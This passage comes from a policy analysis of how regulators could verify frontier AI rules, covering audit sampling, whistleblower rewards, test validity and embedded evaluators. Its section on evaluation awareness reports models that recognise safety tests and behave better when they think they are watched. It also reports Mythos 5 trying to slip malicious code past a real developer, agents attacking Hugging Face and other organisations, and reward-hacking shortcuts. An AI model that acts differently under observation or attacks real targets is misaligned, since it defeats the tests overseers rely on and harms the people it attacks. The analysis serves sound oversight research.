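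Duflo and colleagues estimate with a model that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. It normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

These results are consistent with the deterrence formula, because the extra visits raised p without raising F for ordinary violations. They also show that a regulator shouldn't spread audits evenly when it has a good idea of where the serious breaches are. The formula supports this too, since the audit probability needed to deter a developer rises with the developer's gain from a breach. A model that scores far above its predecessors on hacking tests, or one whose developer is racing a competitor to release,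 deserves more attention than a minor update.

Some random audits are still worth keeping. They can reveal breaches where nobody expected them, and they let a regulator estimate how common breaches are, as the Danish audits did for tax evasion. Targeted audits can't provide that estimate because the regulator has chosen the suspicious cases. Suppose an agency can afford to check 12 of 24 models a year. It might choose eight because of their abilities or the developer's record, then draw four of the other 16 at random. With q at 0.9 and a $1.5 billion fine, the 25% chance of an audit would deter any breach worth less than about $338 million. The agency could put models with more at stake in the targeted group.

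### Drawing from models, claims and logs

A tax authority can choose among millions of taxpayers, but there are only a few frontier developers. If a regulator picked one of six companies each year, each would have a 17% chance of being audited. In the example, that would not deter a breach even if audits caught every one. The regulator's staff would also know little about the other five companies.

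It makes more sense to visit every company each year and choose at random what to examine there. The regulator could pick model versions, including those only employees use, or claims from the company's safety reports. It could also pick checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Testing a few of these would help show whether a dangerous ability appeared before the developer says it did. Inspectors can also read logs from a few randomly chosen days instead of a whole year. When outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited the period they could examine. Choosing the dates at random would prevent a company from doing this.

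This kind of sampling can be very cheap because each check covers something small, while the fine still depends on the whole company's turnover. Suppose a developer publishes 200 safety claims a year, would gain $50 million from falsifying any one of them, and faces a $1.5 billion fine if caught. If q is 0.9, each claim needs only a 3.7% chance of being checked, so checking eight claims at random is enough. At an assumed $20,000 per check, this costs $160,000, compared with $4 million for all 200.

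A court might well refuse to fine a company $1.5 billion over one false sentence. If the fine were $150 million, the regulator would have to check 75 claims, which would cost $1.5 million. That is still less than half the cost of checking every claim, and a leading developer or a reasonably funded agency could pay it.

Sampling is better at catching widespread misconduct than a single hidden breach. If ten of the 200 claims are false and the regulator draws 20, it has a 66% chance of drawing at least one false claim. If it detects 90% of the false claims it checks, its chance of proving at least one false is about 62%. If only one claim is false, the chance of drawing it is 10%. The regulator should therefore always check the most important claims, such as a statement that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and sample from the rest.

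Auditors also have to draw from a complete list. A model version the developer leaves off can't be selected, so part of the audit budget has to go to searching computing bills and staff messages for signs of missing items. Saving checkpoints and logs takes some storage on the developer's side, and a rule would have to set how long to keep them.

### Paying insiders to report

An employee who knows about a breach can reveal it without any audit. Let w be the chance that an insider comes forward with proof, independently of what an audit would find. A developer then escapes only if both the audit and the insider fail to expose it, so its chance of getting caught is

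1 − (1 − p × q) × (1 − w)

In the example with a $1.5 billion fine and a $500 million gain, this chance has to exceed one in three. If q is 0.5, raising w from zero to 20% lowers the required chance of an audit from 67% to 33%. If w were above one in three, insiders alone would deter the breach.

Rewards can raise w at little cost to the taxpayer, because the regulator can pay them out of the fine. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to a successful case, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The minimum reward from a $1.5 billion fine would be $150 million. An AI researcher who expected to lose $10 million in future earnings by reporting an employer might accept that loss for a one in ten chance of the reward. The maximum reward from a $1 million fine would be $300,000, well below the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.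 California's law protects some employees who report dangers but does not pay them, and its penalties are too low to fund large rewards.

Olken's experiment gives some support for paying people to report public harms. In some villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the road money. Missing spending on wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials did not. Workers had a personal interest in recovering their own wages, whereas the benefit of a better road went to the whole village. Employees at an AI company similarly have less personal reason to speak up when the danger is mostly to strangers, and a reward gives them one.

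Olken also tried anonymous comment forms, which villagers could leave in a sealed box. The forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, though not every estimate was statistically significant. They had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out, probably because the heads gave them to people who supported the project. An AI developer's own hotline could fail for the same reason, so employees should be able to report directly to the regulator.

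Rewards also have drawbacks. Someone has to investigate the tips, many of which will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge. If 200 tips arrived in a year and each took a week of work by an investigator paid $300,000 a year, the investigations would cost about $1.2 million. An employee might also wait for a small breach to grow so that the reward is larger, though a regulator can discourage this by paying less for late reports. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee when only a dozen people worked on a test.

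Insiders may see that a manager deleted a bad result or shortened a test, which an outside auditor could easily miss. But they can't report a dangerous ability that nobody at the company has noticed, so a regulator still needs tests that could find it.

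## Do the tests measure what the rules are about?

Random audits and large fines deter a breach only if an audit can detect it. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that gives amateurs material help in starting an epidemic, and the regulator's only test is a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses. Even if the test were free and the regulator ran it on every model, a score of 90% would show only that the model knows a lot of virology, not that an amateur could do anything with its answers. The detection probability q in the deterrence formula would be close to zero, and cheaper testing would not raise it.

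Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to judge. If today's tests have little validity, that limits enforcement more than their price does.

### What a score is supposed to mean

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Many researchers have used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure reasoning. But a model also has to read each problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so one that reasons well can lose marks for a multiplication error. Scores can also overstate how well a model reasons. They fall significantly on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

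Ecological validity is how relevant a test is to real settings. In one benchmark, an agent carries out shopping requests collected from real people, but on a mock website. The score may accurately measure how well the agent shops on that site but poorly predict how well it would shop on a live site whose pages keep changing.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often targeted vague qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty in their scores. Just over half of the papers gave evidence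 that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also left out tests that companies and institutes publish without peer review, including many that a regulator would use. AISI's simulated network attacks, for example, are much closer to a real task than a typical academic benchmark is. But a developer's lawyer could easily challenge a benchmark if its creators never showed that it measures what it is named for.

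### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

By mid-2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether that ability helped beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

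Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing.

Several things could explain the gap between results on the written tests and results in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and a beginner may not recognise a bad answer that an expert would. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and people who used the models requested the right materials no more often than people who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Some participants also used the models badly.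 For example, 40% never uploaded an image.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could cite the main result as evidence that its model gives no material help, while a regulator could cite the top of that range as evidence that it might. The models are also well out of date, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders represented on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design and the analysts did not know who had used AI.

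Still, unlike the written tests, this trial can measure the kind of help that the July FRONTIER text covers. Under that text, help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. The internet-only group shows what people can do with public information, so the difference between the groups measures the help that counts.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests of behaviour have a further problem. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and act differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

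To predict how a model will behave in use, a tester has to assume that it behaves the same way in tests. Let d be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, m its rate when it suspects a test, and s the share of test runs in which it does. The tester then observes

s × m + (1 − s) × d

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester sees misconduct in only 0.2% of runs, a twenty-fifth of the true rate.

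Clean results also become much weaker evidence. Three hundred clean runs would normally show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If only 12 of those runs reveal how the model really behaves, they show only that the rate is probably below 22%. The tester would need 7,500 runs to show that it is probably below 1%, which at $85 a run would raise the bill from $25,500 to about $640,000. If no run revealed how the model really behaves, no number of runs would be enough.

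This example is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may behave no differently, or may even behave worse than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they examined handled these situations worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its score substantially, but in opposite directions.

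*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment, which put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one setting, and peralice calls it tentative. The two studies may not conflict, since a sentence about measuring behaviour also reveals part of the test's purpose.

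An experiment on the internal features of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a result consistent with the Fable result. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers suppressed some of the features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, already makes official results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a set of tests. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. A regulator would reach opposite conclusions about them depending on which explanation is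 right.

That disagreement arose from an incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software developer during one of AISI's hacking evaluations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones in a test could do the same in use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results mean that a regulator can't infer the real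 rate of misconduct directly from a bad test result.

This problem affects tests of ability less, because a model that recognises a hacking test can hide its skill but can't fake a skill it lacks.

### What would a court want from a test?

A regulator can open an investigation on weak evidence, but a fine has to hold up if the developer challenges it. The developer would probably ask whether anyone had set the pass mark before the test, whether a second tester would get the same result, and how often the test is wrong.

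Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, draw on the American laws on how federal agencies assess their own programmes and purchases. These laws show what happens when a legislature makes measurement compulsory, though they don't govern fines on AI developers. A 1993 act requires agencies to compare their results with goals they set in advance, and Ho and colleagues argue that AI evaluation also needs a baseline fixed beforehand. In practice, agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has the same temptation, so someone else should set the pass mark.

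Even careful researchers find it hard to fix a threshold in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount, because they had given participants too little material to produce that much. This correction was reasonable in a scientific study, but a developer's lawyers would dispute it at length in a case about a billion-dollar fine.

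Repeating a test requires a saved copy of the model and a full record of the settings. Two sound methods can also give different results. Ho and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which ordinary testers rated the risk from one application at 5.0 out of 10, while experts who read the records rated it at 3.6. For another application, the experts rated the risk higher than the testers who had tried to break it did. A rule therefore has to specify the method as well as the score.

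The error rate is the hardest of the three to supply. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence consider the method's known or potential error rate, among other factors. State courts in California and New York, where the state AI laws apply, ask mainly whether specialists generally accept a new scientific technique, which would be hard to show for a six-month-old test.

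A police force can find the error rate of a breath test by trying it on samples with a known amount of alcohol, but nobody has a set of frontier models whose danger is already known. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and count how often a test finds it, but that gives the error rate for planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Statistical margins of error, which most benchmark papers leave out, are easier to calculate, but they only show how much a score might vary by chance, and a test with a small margin can still measure the wrong thing.

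Ho and colleagues compare benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), impact assessments and audits, and conclude that none can show what effect a system has in the world, because none has a control group. A benchmark can show that a medical model diagnoses accurately, but not that hospitals using it make fewer mistakes. If a statute depends on whether a model "contributes" to a harm, the regulator may need something closer to the laboratory trial.

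All this matters less if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Weak tests protect the developer when the state must prove that a model is dangerous, but can keep a harmless model off the market when the developer must prove that it is safe.

### Can money buy validity?

Valid tests may exist but cost more, which would make validity part of the cost problem. The laboratory trial supports this. Its participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so at an assumed $25 an hour their pay would have come to about $566,000, before staff and equipment costs. That alone is more than the $364,000 example cost of checking a model.

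A trial large enough to settle the question would cost several times as much. It would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Paying the participants would cost about $3.3 million. Doing this for 24 models a year would cost almost $80 million. The industry could afford that, but the American centre could not on its $10 million budget.

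Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, while the June executive order calls for a month of access before release. A regulator could instead run a trial every year or two on several models of different ability and check whether any cheap test predicts the results. If one did, the regulator could use it between trials, although each new frontier model would be stronger than any in the trials.

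Money can also make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. These conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and they reflect what people really ask for. The method can't show how a model would behave in a situation that no user has created, but it should be good at finding ordinary misconduct. It is cheap for the company that holds the conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence because users' conversations are private. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can check Hsu and Arnesen's comparison either, and its finding that models behave better in real use than in tests is convenient for a developer.

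Outsiders can at least review the tests. Transluce is using its six weeks inside OpenAI to assess how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is gaming a test's scoring instead of doing the task. This work needs skilled people and OpenAI's permission. A law could require companies to allow such reviews and provide money to staff them.

Evaluation awareness is different, because nobody knows how to confirm that the problem has gone away. If a tester builds a more realistic environment and the model mentions tests less often, it may have stopped suspecting them or only stopped saying so. A probe of the model's internals could help, but someone would have to check that the probe works. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that such a check needs data on how the model behaves in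 deployment, which is what the test was supposed to predict. Developers can collect this data after release for everyday misconduct, but they can't wait for data on an act that might kill thousands of people, because the test is meant to help prevent it.

According to the post, a reliable measure of realism would itself be a breakthrough, since developers could use it to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't mean a regulator will be able to buy such a measure next year.

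| Validity problem | Possible remedy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too uncertain to compare with a limit | More runs, statistical tests | Money |
| Written tests don't show whether people get useful help | Trials with a control group | Money and several months |
| Test tasks unlike real use | Replaying real conversations | Access to developers' data |
| No agreed definition of what to measure | A definition and pass mark in the rule | A decision by legislators or regulators |
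| Model behaves differently when it suspects a test | A reliable measure of a test's realism | New science |
| Unknown error rate for rare, catastrophic behaviour | Models known to be dangerous in that way, or a theory that replaces them | New science |

More money would therefore solve many of these problems, especially in tests of what a model can do or help people do. It would help much less with rules that depend on how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. And if a statute requires something it doesn't define, such as that a model be "harmless", a bigger budget would only let testers measure their own interpretation more precisely.

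### Rules that need no capability test

Many duties concern what a company does, and an inspector can check them without knowing what the model can do. To check whether a company reported an incident on time, an inspector can compare the date of the report with the date of the first internal message about it. A company has broken a duty to keep test logs if the logs are missing. For a security rule, the inspector can look at who can copy the model's weights and whether they all need that access.

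These checks cover some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research gives as examples checking whether a company monitors every place it runs a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. An inspector could compare a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones. OpenAI failed to notice for days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a rule on monitoring could have applied to that failure regardless of the agents' benchmark scores. Two inspectors would cost about $50,000 for a month at the salaries assumed in the example bill.

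Conduct rules also have validity problems, though milder ones. A company can follow every security procedure and still be easy to rob, but a regulator can test this by hiring people to attempt a break-in, and a successful break-in is hard to dispute. Reporting rules work only as well as their definition of an incident, and California's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Inspectors also need capability tests when a duty applies only to dangerous models. If a company must strengthen its security once a model can help with biological weapons, an inspector has to prove that the model can do so before proving a breach. Legislators avoid this when they tie duties to computing power or revenue, as California and New York mostly do. But some harmless models are then subject to the full set of duties, and a dangerous model trained with less computing power may escape them.

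A careful company with perfect records can still release a dangerous model, so conduct rules can't fully replace tests. The duty to run a test is itself a conduct rule, and an inspector can easily confirm that a company ran the test on the right date with the right settings. Ho and colleagues describe how the 1993 performance law often turned into paperwork that improved nothing. A duty to run an invalid test could have the same result, even if every company complied fully.

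## Would cheaper verification make binding rules credible?

Even when inspectors know how to check a rule, a developer may break it if checking costs so much that they rarely do it. The argument for making checks cheaper goes like this:

1. A developer that cares mainly about profit obeys a rule only if it expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it would save.
2. The loss it expects depends on the chance that someone proves the breach.
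3. If checking is expensive, regulators and rival developers rarely do it, so that chance is small.
4. A careless developer can then come out ahead by breaking even a rule that is cheap to obey, because obeying always takes some money or time.
5. Its rivals know this and can't trust its promises. For the same reason, the regulator's threat of a fine is empty.
6. Cheaper checks let regulators and rivals check more often, which raises the chance of proof. Cheaper compliance leaves that chance where it was.
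7. So cheaper checks can make a rule credible, and cheaper compliance alone can't.

Cheaper verification can make a binding rule credible, but so can cheaper compliance. Suppose an agency has $3 million a year for a test that costs $3 million and could apply to any of 24 new models. Each model then has about a 4% chance of being tested. If the test catches 90% of breaches and the fine is $1.5 billion, the expected fine for a breach is $56 million, so a developer that would save $100 million by breaking the rule breaks it. If the price of the test falls to $1 million, the agency can run three, the expected fine rises to $169 million, and the developer complies. The developer also complies, just barely, if the test still costs $3 million but cheaper compliance reduces the saving from a breach to $50 million.

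Making compliance cheaper is useless only where nobody checks at all, because even a small saving then makes breaking the rule worthwhile. California is close to this position on rules about what a model can do, because its officials have no power to test models.

### Four kinds of rule

The argument applies to some rules much better than others.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
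| Cheap to obey | Publish a safety framework (California) | Report every critical safety incident (California) |
| Expensive to obey | Hire an independent auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Reduce a model's systemic risks (EU) |

Anyone can look at a company's website to see whether it has published its framework. Checking that it has reported every incident is much harder, because someone has to search its logs for incidents it left out. The argument is mainly about rules that are hard to check in this way.

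Cheaper compliance could turn the EU's duty into another such rule. If an excellent safeguard were free to every developer, reducing risk would cost less, but a regulator still couldn't tell which companies were using it.

An Illinois law signed in July will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The rule looks simpler to check than it is, because officials can easily confirm that a developer commissioned an audit but not that the audit was done well.

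### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

The most favourable historical case is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Under a 1990 law, power companies needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could trade permits. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and companies sent the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter.

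For each ton it emitted without a permit, a company owed $2,000 and had to give up a permit from the following year. Permits mostly cost less than $200 in the 1990s, so cheating made little sense. All 445 generating units in the programme complied in 1995, its first year, and emitted 5.3 million tons, 39% less than their permits allowed. Between 1990 and 2004, power stations' emissions fell by 36%, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal.

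The monitors accounted for roughly 7% of the companies' costs under the programme. They also made trading possible, since nobody would pay for a permit if other companies could pollute without one. If a monitor broke down, the EPA filled the gap with a high emissions estimate, which rose the longer the gap lasted, so a company had no reason to leave it broken. A regulator could treat missing AI test logs the same way.

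However, compliance was also cheaper than expected. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable in the Midwest, and many companies switched to it. The programme shows that near-total compliance is possible when a breach is almost certain to be detected and the fine is automatic, but not how well the monitors would have worked if compliance had been expensive.

### The 1963 test ban

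The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that other countries could collect from aircraft, but the instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three.

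The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a useful comparison because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over the same weapons throughout and agreed to ban only the tests they could detect from a distance. None of the three is known to have deliberately tested in the atmosphere again, while the Americans and Soviets carried out more than a thousand further tests underground.

The two bans differed in more than verification, though. Fallout frightened the public, which gave governments a reason to end atmospheric tests, and weapons designers could accept that ban because they could keep testing underground. The gap between three inspections and seven was also small, which suggests that neither side badly wanted a full ban.

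Later events support that suspicion. Seismology improved greatly, and a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests included plans for a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. In 2006, the network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. Better verification removed one obstacle to a ban, but others remained. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has still not come into force.

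### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from how the car was moving. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The study, published in May 2014, cost no more than about $70,000. Volkswagen later agreed to pay more than $20 billion in American settlements and penalties.

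A cheap test deters cheating only if someone is likely to run it. Portable equipment for road tests had existed for years, but hardly anyone was running them, so the possibility of one did not deter Volkswagen. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines had settled US charges over a similar trick, and regulators then introduced road tests for trucks but not for cars.

The road test also wasn't enough to make Volkswagen admit it had cheated. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. It confessed in September 2015, sixteen months after the study appeared, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models. Without the power to keep cars off the market, regulators might have waited much longer for a confession.

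In 2011, the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted two to four times the limit on the road. National authorities did little about it, and the Commission could not fine a carmaker. After the American case, the EU introduced road tests, and since 2020 the Commission has been able to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Powers and political will do matter, but a cheap test helped create them here by exposing the scandal, which partly answers the objection that they matter more than the cost of checking.

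### Evidence that came without an audit

The Commission can now fine AI developers, and it may soon do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. They concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins at three other organisations by an Anthropic model. The Commission says publicly that it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

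The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so no regulator had to pay for a test to discover them. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The Office requested information on security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU.

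Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the main obstacle to enforcement seems to be a legal dispute that cheaper tests would not resolve. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but that lawyers contest whether the Act covers this. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that the exemption stopped applying once the agents reached the internet.

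This is the best current evidence that legal powers can matter more than cost, but it comes from an unusually visible kind of failure. Another company may notice that it has been attacked, but if a developer skips a safety test or hides a bad result, there may be no victim and nothing to prompt a disclosure.

Punishing companies for what they disclose could also make them disclose less. Suppose a developer expects a fine of $1.5 billion if someone else uncovers an incident it has hidden, and the chance of this is 10%. The expected fine for hiding the incident is then $150 million, so the developer does better to stay silent if disclosing it would bring a larger fine. If cheaper checks raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine for hiding it would rise to $750 million, and the Commission could fine a disclosed incident up to that amount without giving the company a financial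 reason to hide it. Cheaper verification can therefore help even when the regulator relies on companies to report their own incidents.

### Promises between rival developers

Developers also need to check on each other if they are to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both kept a promise, but each gains by breaking it whatever the other does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once.

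Promises to slow down can hardly be made easier to keep, because the main risk is that a rival will gain a lead, and this risk falls only if the rival slows down too. The case for verification is therefore stronger for these promises than for most rules.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the "key step" in making companies' commitments verifiable. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Publishing more reports wouldn't be enough. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

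The most concrete proposal under discussion is a law, suggested by Amodei, that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its future models. Evaluators inside the company could check whether it complied by using access logs, records of who wrote which code, and interviews. Outsiders who can only query the released model could learn almost nothing about whether the company complied.

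How quickly evaluators detect a breach matters a great deal. Let a be what a developer gains per month by secretly breaking the promise, and D the number of months before its rivals find out. They then stop keeping the promise too, which costs the developer b a month for T months. Keeping the promise pays if

a × D < b × T

If a is $300 million, b is $100 million and T is 12 months, the promise holds only if rivals find out within four months. Reports every three months, as GovAI recommends for embedded assessments, would be frequent enough, but a yearly audit would not. The formula also applies only if rivals can still catch up. If a few months of secret work could give one developer a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation would not deter that developer.

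Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators, and the evidence most likely to convince them may be the most damaging for a company to share, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Evaluators could avoid this problem by answering a narrow question, such as whether anyone used the new model for research during the waiting period, since a "no" would reveal very little.

It would help if the same evaluators worked at several companies. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. METR already has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the two companies give them different access. As Anthropic acknowledges, there are no standards yet for what embedded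 evaluators should see or how they should report it, so rivals can't easily compare the evaluators' findings.

Such an agreement may also need a government's help. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators just as it began to break its promise.

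A promise may achieve little even if it is perfectly verified. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which he expects would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept using it. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and he stresses that the longer period's effect is very uncertain.

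Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Evaluators could probably check this more easily than a waiting period, because they could add up the usage recorded in computing logs. To enforce a waiting period, they would have to decide whether a model is "significantly" stronger than the last one, and a company could release many small improvements instead of one large one.

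Embedded evaluators at American companies also can't see what developers in China are doing. Amodei's plan leaves this to a later stage of international coordination, and he concedes that verifying compliance would be a challenge. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he doubts a domestic agreement would be enough.

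### Could cheaper checks backfire?

A cheap standard test is easier to cheat on because developers know what to expect. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it. Regulators can make this harder by changing the tests and by letting auditors choose their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, instead of confirming results on measures the company picked. The power-station monitors ran all the time, so there was no separate test to recognise. Monitoring a model's ordinary use has the same advantage, though it shows only how the model behaves in situations that have already come up.

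Regulators might also respond to lower prices by demanding more tests. If the example bill fell from $364,000 to $165,000 and a regulator then required three checks per model instead of one, the total cost would rise to $495,000. A leading developer could easily pay this, and the extra checks would be worthwhile if they looked for different problems. Delay is a bigger concern, because three checks in a row could hold up a model for months. A limit on total testing days would prevent this without restricting what testers look for.

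Finally, companies may resist a rule more strongly once someone can enforce it, because they have little reason to lobby against a duty that nobody can check. When checks become cheap, companies may push for smaller fines, narrower definitions or a smaller budget for the regulator. The US body that oversees financial auditors has similarly faced cuts and attempts to abolish it.

Companies that already comply have a reason to want checks on their competitors. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to host evaluators, as Anthropic already does. The requirement would add little to Anthropic's costs and remove any advantage its rivals gain from not hosting evaluators, so it would serve Anthropic's interests as well as safety.

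Companies might also accept inspections in return for protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei rejects both trades. He argues that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability alone would be enough. Lawmakers should be wary of such a trade even if inspections become very cheap, because inspectors can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for, and a lawsuit may then be the victims' only remedy.
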